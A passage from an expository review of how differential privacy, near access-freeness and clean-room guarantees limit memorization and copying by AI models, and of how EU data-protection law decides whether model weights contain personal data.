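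The noise seems essential. When Noor and colleagues clipped the gradients but added no noise, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced every item that appeared 50 times. Clipping alone delayed extraction in some models but increased it at 50 copies in another.

Privacy audits usually measure membership inference rather than extraction, because it is easier and corresponds directly to the definition of differential privacy. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), a paper on auditing DP software, describes the general procedure. The auditor chooses a data set and an unusual extra record, called a canary, then flips a coin to decide whether to include the canary in a training run. After each run, a test scores the model on how likely it is that the canary was in the data. The auditor repeats this many times, turns the scores into yes-or-no guesses and counts the correct ones.

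*Canaries in the Bank* gives the conversion to ε. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) rearranges the definition into:

ε ≥ log((true-positive rate − δ) ÷ false-positive rate)

If the test detects the canary in 50% of the runs that include it and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. An audit therefore gives a lower limit on the true ε, while the developer's proof gives an upper limit. If the audited lower limit exceeds the promised upper limit, the proof or the software is wrong, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains.

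*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that published audits of DP-SGD often come within 30% of the promised ε. For example, an audit might show that ε is at least 5.6 where the proof guarantees at most 8. The proofs therefore usually do not greatly overstate DP-SGD's leakage, at least in the worst case.

Some of the remaining gap comes from what the auditor can see and do. The usual proof covers an observer who sees the weights after every step, but most developers release only the final model. The first audits to come close to the limit also let the auditor set the canary's gradient directly, which nobody can do by writing an ordinary document. Later audits came close with only the final model, and one did so using an ordinary planted image. Auditors also measure less leakage when they pick a canary that barely affects the model.

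The gap also has a statistical cause. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and guesses correctly every time. The false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, so the audit can't establish an ε above about 5.8. To establish ε = 8, the auditor would need nearly 9,000 models of each kind, again with no wrong guesses. Auditors often use statistical shortcuts to avoid training so many models, and Modi and colleagues warn that these can overstate the lower limit. Repeating the full training thousands of times is infeasible for a model like VaultGemma, which Google trained on 2,048 chips.

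A low audit result is weak evidence of low leakage. Modi and colleagues changed DP-SGD to discard unusual examples during training, which left the proven ε the same but brought the audited ε close to zero. They acknowledge that either the change reduces leakage or current audits fail to detect the leakage.

Even an audit that comes close to the limit doesn't show that anyone can extract a secret. In the models that Noor and colleagues fine-tuned without full DP, one of the stronger membership tests scored only 0.544 at predicting which secrets they could extract, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

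### Is there a safe value of ε?

A common objection to DP is that nobody can say what value of ε is safe, so developers choose whatever value gives an acceptable model. Modi and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to illustrate the pressure to choose a high value. In a 2022 summary of the best results, private models reached about 60% accuracy at ε near 1 and exceeded 80% only at ε near 8, while non-private models exceeded 99%. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 3,000, which sounds like very little protection.

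The same value of ε can also represent different guarantees. Some researchers compare data sets with and without one record, while others compare data sets in which one record has been replaced. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε = 2 under the first convention may be only ε = 4 under the second. The unit of privacy usually matters more. For someone whose details appear in many sequences, ε = 8 per person can be much stronger than ε = 2 per sequence.

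However, ε has exact consequences once the developer has stated the unit, the convention and δ. Che and colleagues calculate how hard a secret must be to guess for DP to keep the chance of extraction below a chosen level. For each unit of ε, the secret needs about 1.44 more bits of unpredictability, and a random digit provides about 3.3 bits. To keep the chance below 1% for a single guess, a random secret in one record needs at least three digits at ε = 2, six at ε = 8 and nine at ε = 14. A long random password in a single record would be safe from extraction at all three values, provided δ is tiny.

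Membership is a yes-or-no fact, so there is little uncertainty about it to begin with. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows someone to identify the clinic's patients with up to 99.97% accuracy. The same value can therefore be adequate for passwords and nearly worthless for hiding who attended a clinic. This seems a good reply to the claim that ε is meaningless, but it also implies that no single value is safe for every purpose. A regulator that wanted to treat models below some ε as anonymous would have to specify the unit, the convention, δ and the kind of disclosure it wanted to prevent.

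### Rare cases

Another objection is that a model may need to memorize rare examples to be accurate. Feldman (2019) argues this for classifiers in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. He counts an example's label as memorized if the classifier predicts it correctly after training on the example but probably wouldn't have otherwise. This is different from storing the example's text.

His argument starts from the observation that many data sets have a long tail, meaning a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. A collection of bird photographs might contain thousands of sparrows and a single picture of some unusual species. That picture could be a one-off, or it could represent a species that will turn up occasionally in future data, and one example isn't enough to tell which. Memorizing the label of a one-off does little harm, but failing to memorize the label of a species that turns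 up again causes errors later, so the most accurate learner memorizes both.

Feldman calculates the added error for a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples well has an error rate about seven percentage points higher.

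A small ε rules out this kind of memorization. By Che and colleagues' formula, training on an example can raise the model's probability of predicting that example's label by at most 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1. The accuracy loss is also largest for groups with few examples in the data, so a medical model trained with differential privacy could be less accurate for patients with unusual conditions.

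Recent experiments suggest that language models have a similar problem with rare facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The articles included 124 on AI topics, mostly too recent for the model's original training data. The researchers had the model write articles on those topics and used software to check each factual claim against the originals. Without DP, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so training at ε = 8 apparently taught it nothing useful about these topics.

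When the private models hadn't learned something, they made false statements instead of leaving it out. In further experiments, Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. Under stricter guarantees, the model failed to learn facts even at the highest frequencies they tested.

Feldman's theorem is about labels, so it does not show that accurate models must leak private text. A model could learn that an unusual X-ray shows a certain disease without being able to reproduce the patient's name. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, notes that models are likely to memorize all the rare examples, but that only some of these affect accuracy on new data. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory, but it is unclear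 how far the result extends to more typical data sets.

By definition, DP limits the influence of any single record, whether it contains someone's phone number or the only description of a rare disease, so it can also prevent a model from learning useful information. A developer can reduce this loss by training on public text without DP and then fine-tuning on sensitive records with it. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not significantly damage what GPT-J had already learned. But public text contains personal information too, and the *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

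## Formal guarantees designed for copyright

Differential privacy limits everything a model can learn from a single record, including facts and ideas that copyright does not protect. It also restricts what the weights contain, including information that no user ever sees. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed near access-freeness (NAF), a guarantee meant to fit copyright better.

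### Near access-freeness

A US plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to her work and that the two works are substantially similar. NAF reflects both requirements by comparing the model with a "safe" model whose training data didn't include the work. A model is k-near access-free if the following holds for every prompt, every copyrighted work C in the training data and every possible output:

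P(output from the model) ≤ 2^k × P(output from a model that never saw C)

At k = 0 the two models must behave identically, and each further bit of k doubles the permitted ratio.

The limit on copying follows in one step. Take every output that is substantially similar to C, write down the inequality for each, and add up both sides:

chance that the model copies C ≤ 2^k × chance that the safe model copies C

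The safe model can normally match C only by accident, so its chance of doing so should be tiny. Suppose it would produce a 50-token passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the highest figure Lemley and Cooper report for text a model hasn't seen. With k = 10, the limit is about 10⁻¹³. With k = 50, it is about 11%, and above 53 bits there is no limit. Vyas and colleagues note that k corresponds to derivation similarity, the measure Scheffler and colleagues proposed for comparing two finished works.

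If a user pastes a whole poem into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model will repeat it, so NAF permits the real model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable because people don't blame a word processor when a user pastes a poem into it.

NAF constrains only a model's outputs. A model whose weights encoded the entire training set could satisfy it if the model's outputs stayed close to those of the safe models. Satisfying NAF would therefore be little help to a developer in a court that treats the weights as a copy, as the Munich court did.

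### Building a near access-free model

The basic algorithm works with any ordinary training method and adds no noise:

1. Split the training data into two halves, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each half.
3. For a given prompt, assign every possible output the smaller of the two models' probabilities.
4. Add up these smaller values to get a total, Z, and divide each value by Z so that they sum to 1.

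Every work is missing from one half of the training data, so one of the two models is always safe for it. The table adapts an example from Vyas and colleagues in which each model has memorized a passage from a different book.

| Output | Model 1 (saw book A) | Model 2 (saw book B) | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from book A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passage from book B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
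| Ordinary text X | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Ordinary text Y | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

In this example, each model copies a book half the time, but the combined model never does. Z, which measures how much the two models overlap, is 0.5, so no output is more than twice as likely under the combined model as under either original model, and k is 1. In general, the combined model's probability for an output is at most either model's probability divided by Z, which gives k = log₂(1/Z). This makes k small when the models mostly agree and about 10 when Z is 0.001. If a work appears in as many as m records, the developer needs to split the data into m + 1 parts instead of two, so that at least one part lacks the work.

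A variant samples outputs from a third model, trained on all the data, and rejects any output that is more than 2^k times as likely under that model as under either safe model. Vyas and colleagues tried this on a model that generates small photographs, after adding many copies of two extra images to its training data. With k = 500, the filter rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied either added image.

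Even with a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, the guarantee can keep the probability of an exact copy very low. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce a particular image, exact in every pixel, with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, and multiplying this by 2⁵⁰⁰ gives a limit below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. They give no such estimate for a recognisable but inexact copy, which is what matters for copyright and is far more likely to arise by chance.

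Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* that the values of k in that work range from about 10 to 1,000. They add that when the safe models disagree strongly about a prompt, existing NAF algorithms may be unable to meet a strict k, whereas a developer using differential privacy can strengthen the guarantee by adding more noise.

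*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting the data by using a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, it mixes the small model's probabilities with those of a large conventional model, moving towards the large model only as far as a budget allows. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the budget starts lower if the prompt looks like text that the large model has memorized.

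The experiments paired a safe model of 1.8 billion weights with Llama 3.1 70B and tested the pair on extracts from 16 copyrighted novels. Among the settings that removed at least 75% of the large model's excess copying, the best produced output that scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.0 for the small model alone. In generated biographies, 53% of the factual claims had support, compared with 9% for the small model. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone.

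The formal guarantee behind these results is weaker than the one above because it limits an average over outputs instead of every output. If the safe model would produce a passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, as in the earlier example, another model could output it one time in three, behave exactly like the safe model otherwise, and use only about 17 bits of an average budget. A 17-bit limit on every output would keep the passage's probability to at most about 10⁻¹¹. The measured reduction in copying is therefore better practical support for the method than the theorem is. He and colleagues also tested a version that limits every output, which did better on fluency but worse on factual accuracy.

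### How a near access-free model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that NAF doesn't prevent copying. Its first counterexample concerns prompts that contain a work's ideas but none of its protected expression.

Imagine a training method that produces an ordinary language model and also builds an index of the training data, listing each work under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description in the index, the model returns the work. Otherwise it writes ordinary text. Cohen's example is a prompt asking for rhyming advice about getting on in life, facing fear and loneliness, and being in charge of your actions, which would return Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

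When the splitting algorithm is applied to this method, only model 1 has the book, and it outputs the book with probability 1. Model 2 writes ordinary text, but because it can produce every possible text, it has a minuscule chance of writing the book by accident, say 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The smaller of the two probabilities is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the book and zero for every other text, because model 1 never outputs anything else. Dividing by the total, which is also 10⁻¹⁰⁰, gives the book a probability of 1.

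The theorem about the algorithm still holds because k depends on the prompt, and for this prompt k is about 332 bits, far too high to limit anything. A developer could make the model refuse to answer whenever Z is too small. In the variant that samples and rejects, the same construction can make the software reject outputs forever instead of printing the book.

Nobody trains models with such an index, but there is some evidence that real models can fail similarly. In *VA3*, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023) attacked a text-to-image model with prompts a few words long. Cohen reports that the original caption of a target image produced an infringing picture in 0.40% of single attempts, and a specially optimised prompt did so in 8.52%. Keeping the best of many attempts raised these figures to 13.64% and 77.36%. Cohen regards this as strong but not conclusive evidence, because the researchers fixed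 the share of outputs to accept rather than k.

His second counterexample applies even if k is small for every prompt. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its output doesn't depend on any book. The real model answers the prompt "1" with the first bit of its training data, the prompt "2" with the second bit, and so on. Each correct bit has a probability of 1 under the real model and 1/2 under the safe model, so the ratio is 2 and the real model satisfies NAF with k = 1. A user who enters the numbers in order recovers the whole data set.

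Reducing k only slows this extraction. At k = 0.1, the model can still give the correct bit about 53.6% of the time, so the user can recover each bit by repeating its prompt until the majority answer is clear. Differential privacy's limit holds for any number of prompts because it applies to the trained model itself, whereas NAF applies separately to each output.

Cohen calls a training method tainted if it allows copying of this kind. Specifically, one fixed procedure for using the trained models must work for every possible data set and every work in it. Given only the work's unprotected ideas, the procedure must, with probability above 99%, output something substantially similar to a work in the data set. Because the procedure is fixed before anyone chooses the data, it can't contain the text of the works, so the expression must come from the model. Both of Cohen's constructions are tainted,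 and NAF allows both.

These examples are deliberately extreme, and Cohen accepts that NAF may provide useful protection in many natural settings. But the problem with repeated prompts also matters for ordinary models. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the budget covered outputs of up to 200 tokens. Someone who fed each output back in as the next prompt, as Cooper and colleagues did to extract *Harry Potter*, would get a new budget each time. The method does reduce the budget when a prompt looks memorized, but a limit that is adequate for one page may still be too loose to protect a whole book.

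### Clean-room copyright protection

Cohen's alternative is named after clean-room design, a way of reverse engineering a product without copying it. A team that never sees the product builds a compatible one from a description of what the original does. Any similarities in expression then result from independent work.

For each copyrighted work, Cohen imagines a clean room in which the same user, with the same outside knowledge, uses a model trained by the same method on data that excludes the work and everything that stems from it. A parody or an adaptation stems from the original, for example, as does a plain copy. He then defines two terms:

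- A user is β-blameless if, whichever copyrighted work the clean room excludes, her chance of producing something substantially similar to it there is at most β. The same limit covers works from which nothing in the training data stems.
- A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a probability κ of copying any copyrighted work when she uses the real model.

A children's author who owns *Green Eggs and Ham* can be blameless if she would be unlikely to copy it in the clean room, where the model was trained without it. Someone who types the book into a prompt and asks for it back would copy it even there, so the guarantee doesn't cover him. Both counterexamples to NAF fail to meet the guarantee, because a user who knows only a book's ideas would almost never produce its wording in the clean room but reliably gets it from the real model. Cohen proves that no tainted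 method is clean, assuming that authors can express the same ideas in many dissimilar ways.

### What differential privacy guarantees in the clean room

Cohen also proves that differentially private training is clean if the data set is golden, meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. A golden data set could include the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could include any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. Vyas and colleagues had used "golden dataset" to mean data that someone has checked is licensed or free of copyright, but Cohen points out that a licensed adaptation can still lead a model to copy the original without permission.

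In a golden data set, excluding one copyrighted work removes at most one record. If that record is the unit of privacy, the definition of differential privacy gives, for each work:

chance of copying the work ≤ e^ε × β + δ

Let N be the number of copyrighted works from which something in the data stems. Adding up this limit over all N works, and adding β for the chance of resembling some other copyrighted work by accident, gives Cohen's theorem. The training method is (κ, β)-clean for any κ that satisfies:

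κ ≥ (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ

Cohen contrasts someone writing a wedding toast, who might accept a 10% risk of copying, with Stephen King writing his next bestseller, who might accept a risk of one in a billion. The table shows how small β must be for each of them if δ is zero. The last column shows the limit on copying for a user whose β is 10⁻⁹.

| ε | Copyrighted works, N | β needed for a 10% risk | β needed for a risk of 10⁻⁹ | Limit on copying at β = 10⁻⁹ |
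|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.015% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.15% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.3% |
| 5 | 200,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3% |

Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The guarantee is good enough for the toast in all four cases at 10⁻⁹, but in none of them at 10⁻⁶. The novelist needs a β between about 150,000 and 30 million times smaller than 10⁻⁹, and Cohen suggests that he not use the model.

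A nonzero δ can make the bound useless by itself. With 200,000 works and a δ of 10⁻⁵, a common choice in experiments, the term Nδ is 2, and a bound above 1 places no limit on a probability. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would add about 0.002%, which is negligible in the toast example but far too much in the novelist example.

Much of the weakness comes from adding the risks over all N works. For a single work, the limit at ε = 5 and β = 10⁻⁹ is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Cohen expects the total could be much lower if it included only works whose ideas resemble what the user is making. A photorealistic picture of a bird, for instance, has practically no chance of infringing *The Cat in the Hat*.

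Repetition is a more serious problem. The guarantee still holds for any work that meets the golden condition, even if others don't. But if five records derive from one novel, group privacy raises its ε from 5 to 25, and the factor e^ε to about 70 billion. The bound then exceeds 1 even when β is 10⁻⁹, so it gives no limit. Popular books are the most exposed because people copy, quote and adapt them most.

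Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden data set large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch. He thinks a set of tens of thousands of items would be feasible, though expensive, and could be enough for fine-tuning. But the model being fine-tuned would then be part of the clean room. If it had already memorized a novel that isn't in the fine-tuning data, a user who accidentally triggered a passage from it would not count as blameless. The theorem would protect her from copying the fine-tuning data, but not from copying works the model memorized during the original developer's training.

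No one, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless either. Cohen admits he has no good argument that people can keep β small enough, except that they are constantly exposed to copyrighted works and mostly don't copy them. This seems plausible for a careful writer, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure a probability of one in a billion.

### Too strict and too lenient

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?*, argue that guarantees of this kind don't match what copyright protects. Differential privacy and NAF require the model to behave much as it would have without a given work, but copyright law often allows a new work to draw heavily on an old one, and sometimes encourages it.

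They list several kinds of lawful influence that these guarantees would suppress. Anyone may use a work whose copyright has expired, or the ideas and facts in a work that is still protected, as the television network CBS did when it drew on an author's theories about the gangster John Dillinger. A parody can be fair use even if it copies recognisable expression, as in the Supreme Court's 1994 decision on 2 Live Crew's version of "Oh, Pretty Woman".

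If only one half of the data contains a novel, only the model trained on that half can describe its plot. NAF's smaller-value rule then suppresses the correct description for the same reason that it suppresses a memorized page. *SoK* likewise notes that a model satisfying NAF couldn't answer questions about a book's plot if a model without access to the book couldn't.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues show why it is difficult to fix this by letting the safe model for a novel learn the novel's plot but not its wording. The final model also has to stay close to the safe models for all the other works, so if any of those can't describe the plot, the final model can't either. Every safe model would therefore need to have learned everything that the law permits from every work, and someone would need to decide in advance what that includes.

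The guarantees can also be too lenient, because protected expression often appears in more than one place. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, who had authorised only one. If a model's training data includes Warhol's portraits but not the photograph, an output could still infringe Goldsmith's copyright by reproducing her expression from the portraits. Comparing the model with one trained without the photograph would not detect this, because the photograph is in neither model's training data.

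Cohen agrees that mathematics can't replace copyright law, but says that neither he nor Vyas and colleagues proposed this. He wants conditions that are sufficient to prevent copying, not a definition of infringement. On that view, a condition that is too strict still works but could be improved, while one that is too lenient fails. He answers the Warhol example with the golden condition, which allows at most one of the 16 portraits in the data because they all stem from Goldsmith's photograph.

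This is a good answer on leniency, although it leaves the hardest work to whoever prepares the data, who must make legal judgments about which works derive from which. It is less satisfying on strictness, because a guarantee that prevents a model from learning facts found in only one book has a real drawback, as the experiments with private fine-tuning showed. Such a guarantee may suit a developer who volunteers for it, but it would be a poor condition for a court to impose on everyone. Elkin-Koren and colleagues would still use measurement to help judges apply vague concepts such as originality more predictably, but not as a yes-or-no test of infringement.

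### Whether a counterfactual source is a defence

Vyas and colleagues hoped that a defendant might use NAF to argue in court that his output is close to what a model without access to the plaintiff's work would have produced. They acknowledged that courts might not accept this argument. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, reply that under copyright law, someone who copied a work can't defend himself by showing that he would otherwise have copied the same text from somewhere else.

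They rely on a 1936 remark by the judge Learned Hand that if a man who had never read Keats somehow composed "Ode on a Grecian Urn" again, he would own a copyright in his version. Someone who copied that version would infringe, even though they could freely copy the identical words from Keats.

Cohen accepts that the defence fails. If the output is substantially similar to a book in the training data, the defendant had access to the book through the model, however improbable the output was. Once it is clear that the text came from the book, comparing the model with one that never saw the book no longer helps. NAF's only legal value is then that it makes infringing outputs less likely.

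Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose changing the law so that an output infringes a work if and only if the system could not have generated it without that work in the training data. Under their rule, a convincing imitation of Cormac McCarthy's style might infringe without copying a sentence, while a close copy of a conventional story might be lawful because other works could have led to the same text. The rule would thus be much broader than current law in some cases and much narrower in others. It is also hard to apply to language models, because it depends on what a system could generate at all, and a language model gives every possible text some probability.

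### Testing for access and reconstruction

NAF and clean-room protection are about what users receive. In *The Access–Similarity Lens* (2026), Saha, Huang and colleagues instead ask whether the model itself is a copy. They turn the legal requirements of access and similarity into two games between a plaintiff and a developer.

In the access game, the developer tosses a coin to decide whether to include the items that share protected expression with the plaintiff's work in the training data. The plaintiff receives the model, her own work and the rest of the data, and must guess whether those items were included. The developer guarantees a limit on how often any method can detect the items when they were included, given a maximum rate of false accusations. This is membership inference, except that the plaintiff doesn't need to know which items share her expression.

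In the similarity game, the plaintiff must reconstruct the work from the model. She starts with partial information, such as a caption or a description, and succeeds if her reconstruction is within a chosen distance of the original. The guarantee limits her chance of success.

Differential privacy provides both guarantees, through essentially the same limits on membership inference and extraction as in the previous section. If several items share the work's expression, ε must cover them all together. Saha and colleagues also extend Cohen's counterexample by constructing, for any k above zero, a near access-free model from which someone who only sends prompts can detect and reconstruct a particular work almost every time.

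They tested both approaches by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on text and the image model Stable Diffusion on captioned pictures. Differentially private training substantially reduced the success of attempts to detect and reconstruct training items. The sample-and-reject version of NAF offered only marginal protection, and making it stricter barely helped. This is not very surprising, since NAF was never meant to hide what the weights contain. The differentially private models performed somewhat worse. On creative writing, for example, the fluency score fell from 3.86 to 3.58 out of 5 at ε = 5, while the NAF version scored 4.24.

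The experiments included values of ε as high as 50, where the factor e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹ and the limits rule out nothing of practical interest. Saha and colleagues measured real protection there against the attacks they tried, but the guarantee doesn't explain it.

Their framework has the advantage that a plaintiff can disprove a developer's claim by finding a method that succeeds more often than the claimed limit allows. No one can test Cohen's guarantee this way, because no one can verify that a user is blameless. In practice, disproving a developer's claim would be difficult, because the limits apply to success rates over many training runs, and a lawsuit is usually about one model that is too expensive to train again.

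The access game also fits the legal question less well than its name suggests, because the developer's records of the training data can establish access whether or not anyone can detect the book from the weights. The similarity game is closer to the dispute over whether weights are a copy, because it measures how much of the work someone can recover and how much they must already know. But before the game can produce an answer, someone must choose what distance counts as similar and what information the plaintiff starts with.

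## When a model counts as containing personal data

Copyright protects an author's wording, while data protection law covers information about people regardless of its wording. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, but not to anonymous information. A company can store, copy and sell a model's weights without regard to the GDPR if they are anonymous. Otherwise, it needs a legal basis to do so, and people in the training data may be able to have information about them corrected or erased. Regulators decide whether a model is anonymous, a yes-or-no question, by judging a probability.

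### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". Regulators have to consider objective factors, such as the cost of identifying the person, the time it would take and the available technology.

The European Court of Justice applied this test in *Breyer* (2016) to a website that logged its visitors' temporary IP addresses. Only the visitors' internet providers could connect the addresses to names. The court held that the addresses were still personal data for the website's operator if it had a lawful way to obtain the names, for example after a cyberattack. A method wouldn't count if it was illegal, or if it took so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification was insignificant.

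The likely audience also matters. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the Court considered a press release that didn't name the person it described. Because the release was meant for journalists, the Court took into account what investigative journalists could find out, not only what an average reader could. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes a model's weights should probably assume that some people who download them know how to run extraction attacks.

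### The Hamburg position

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks names and sentences into tokens, and that the weights record only numerical relationships between tokens, none of which refers to a particular person. On this view, the GDPR covers the training data, the prompts and the outputs, but not the model. The authority knew about research on extraction attacks but doubted that anyone was reasonably likely to use them.

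The argument about tokens fails because it would apply equally to a hard disk, which can hold a patient's file even though no single bit on it refers to a particular person. The argument about effort is better, but it can't be true of every model, since Subramani and colleagues extracted some personal details from Pythia with a single prompt each. In Hamburg's favour, those prompts contained surrounding text that a stranger usually wouldn't have.

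### The two conditions in Opinion 28/2024

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, when a model counts as containing personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board concluded that regulators can't treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and must assess each one. It reasoned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that encoded information can still relate to a person if software can recover it.

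Some models can't be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. For other models, a regulator should accept a claim of anonymity only if both of these are insignificant for any person whose data the developer used:

1. the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model
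2. the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

The Board uses "extraction" more narrowly than computer scientists do, mainly to mean deducing data from the model itself with little or no use of a query interface. The Board explicitly includes probabilistic extraction, so a developer can't dismiss a phone number because the model produces it only some of the time.

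Because there are two conditions, a safeguard can help meet one without helping to meet the other. An output filter may stop a chatbot's users from obtaining phone numbers, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights from extracting them. The Board accepts that regulators may require less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one released to the public, but says regulators should also consider unintended disclosure of the model.

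A developer can benefit greatly if its model is found to be anonymous. If a company trains a model unlawfully but then anonymizes it, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, as long as this involves no personal data. The earlier violation shouldn't make the later use unlawful. If personal data remains in the model, the effect of unlawful training depends on the circumstances, and another company that deploys the model should have checked how the developer obtained the data.

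### The evidence the Board accepts

The developer has to demonstrate anonymity. The Board suggests that regulators consider:

- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it excluded unsuitable ones
- steps to remove, reduce or pseudonymise personal data before training
- training methods that reduce memorization, including differential privacy
- measures that restrict what the model outputs
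- code reviews and audits showing that the developer built the model as planned
- tests against known attacks, including membership inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction
- documentation, including risk assessments, the ratio of training data to parameters, measures of how likely re-identification is, and who ran which tests

None of these is conclusive. The Board notes that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule.

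The Board's opinion sets no numerical cut-off for extraction probability, query budget or ε. "Insignificant" is therefore an open-ended standard applied to a probability, and measurements are evidence of whether a model meets it.

Any numerical threshold for the likelihood would also need to specify a number of queries. Suppose that a prompt containing a woman's name produces her phone number with a probability of one in 100,000. A stalker who sends 100 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of getting it. If users ask about her a million times, about ten of the responses will contain it. The Board's conditions cover both accidental disclosure and deliberate attempts, but the Board doesn't say over how many queries to measure the likelihood.

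It is also unclear whether to assess the risk for each person or across everyone in the training data. If the data covers ten million people and each has a one-in-a-million chance of exposure, the developer should expect the model to expose about ten of them. The words "for any data subject" most naturally mean that each person's risk must be insignificant, which this model might satisfy. Under that reading, a low average risk wouldn't be enough if the model reliably gave out one person's data.

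### EDPS v SRB and the draft guidelines

Nine months after the Board's opinion, the European Court of Justice ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the SRB could connect to people.

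In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for the recipient, as Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises. It also held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. The SRB still lost on its duty to tell people about the recipients of their data, because that duty applied when it collected the comments, and it could identify the commenters then.

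The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply this relative approach generally. In one example, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute itself could identify the patients. If the institute were analysing the records on the hospital's behalf, the answer for both would depend on whether the hospital could identify them.

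The relative approach probably helps less with a language model than it helped Deloitte. Deloitte lacked the key to the codes, but a model that outputs someone's name and phone number together already identifies that person. A company holding the weights can usually run the same extraction software as anyone else. The approach may help a customer more if they can only send prompts, since they arguably don't hold the weights.

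Under the draft's three criteria, nobody should be able to isolate a person's record, link it to other data about them, or infer information about them. Data that meets all three is safely anonymous, while data that fails one may still be anonymous but needs further analysis. The Board took comments until 30 October 2026. Once final, the guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

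### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the change would have established that data isn't necessarily personal even if it could be used to identify someone. The EDPB objected, as did Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Wiewiórowski said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

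On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their position in the Council of the EU. They kept the existing definition instead of supporting the Commission's version, and added a provision on pseudonymisation. Negotiations on a final text can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. The privacy group noyb had more than 1,000 proposed amendments to analyse in *Ranking* (2026). The German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned in a 17 November headline on *Digitaler Omnibus*, the page that collects its coverage. The old definition therefore remained in force at the start of December 2026.

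### Singling out as a mathematical definition

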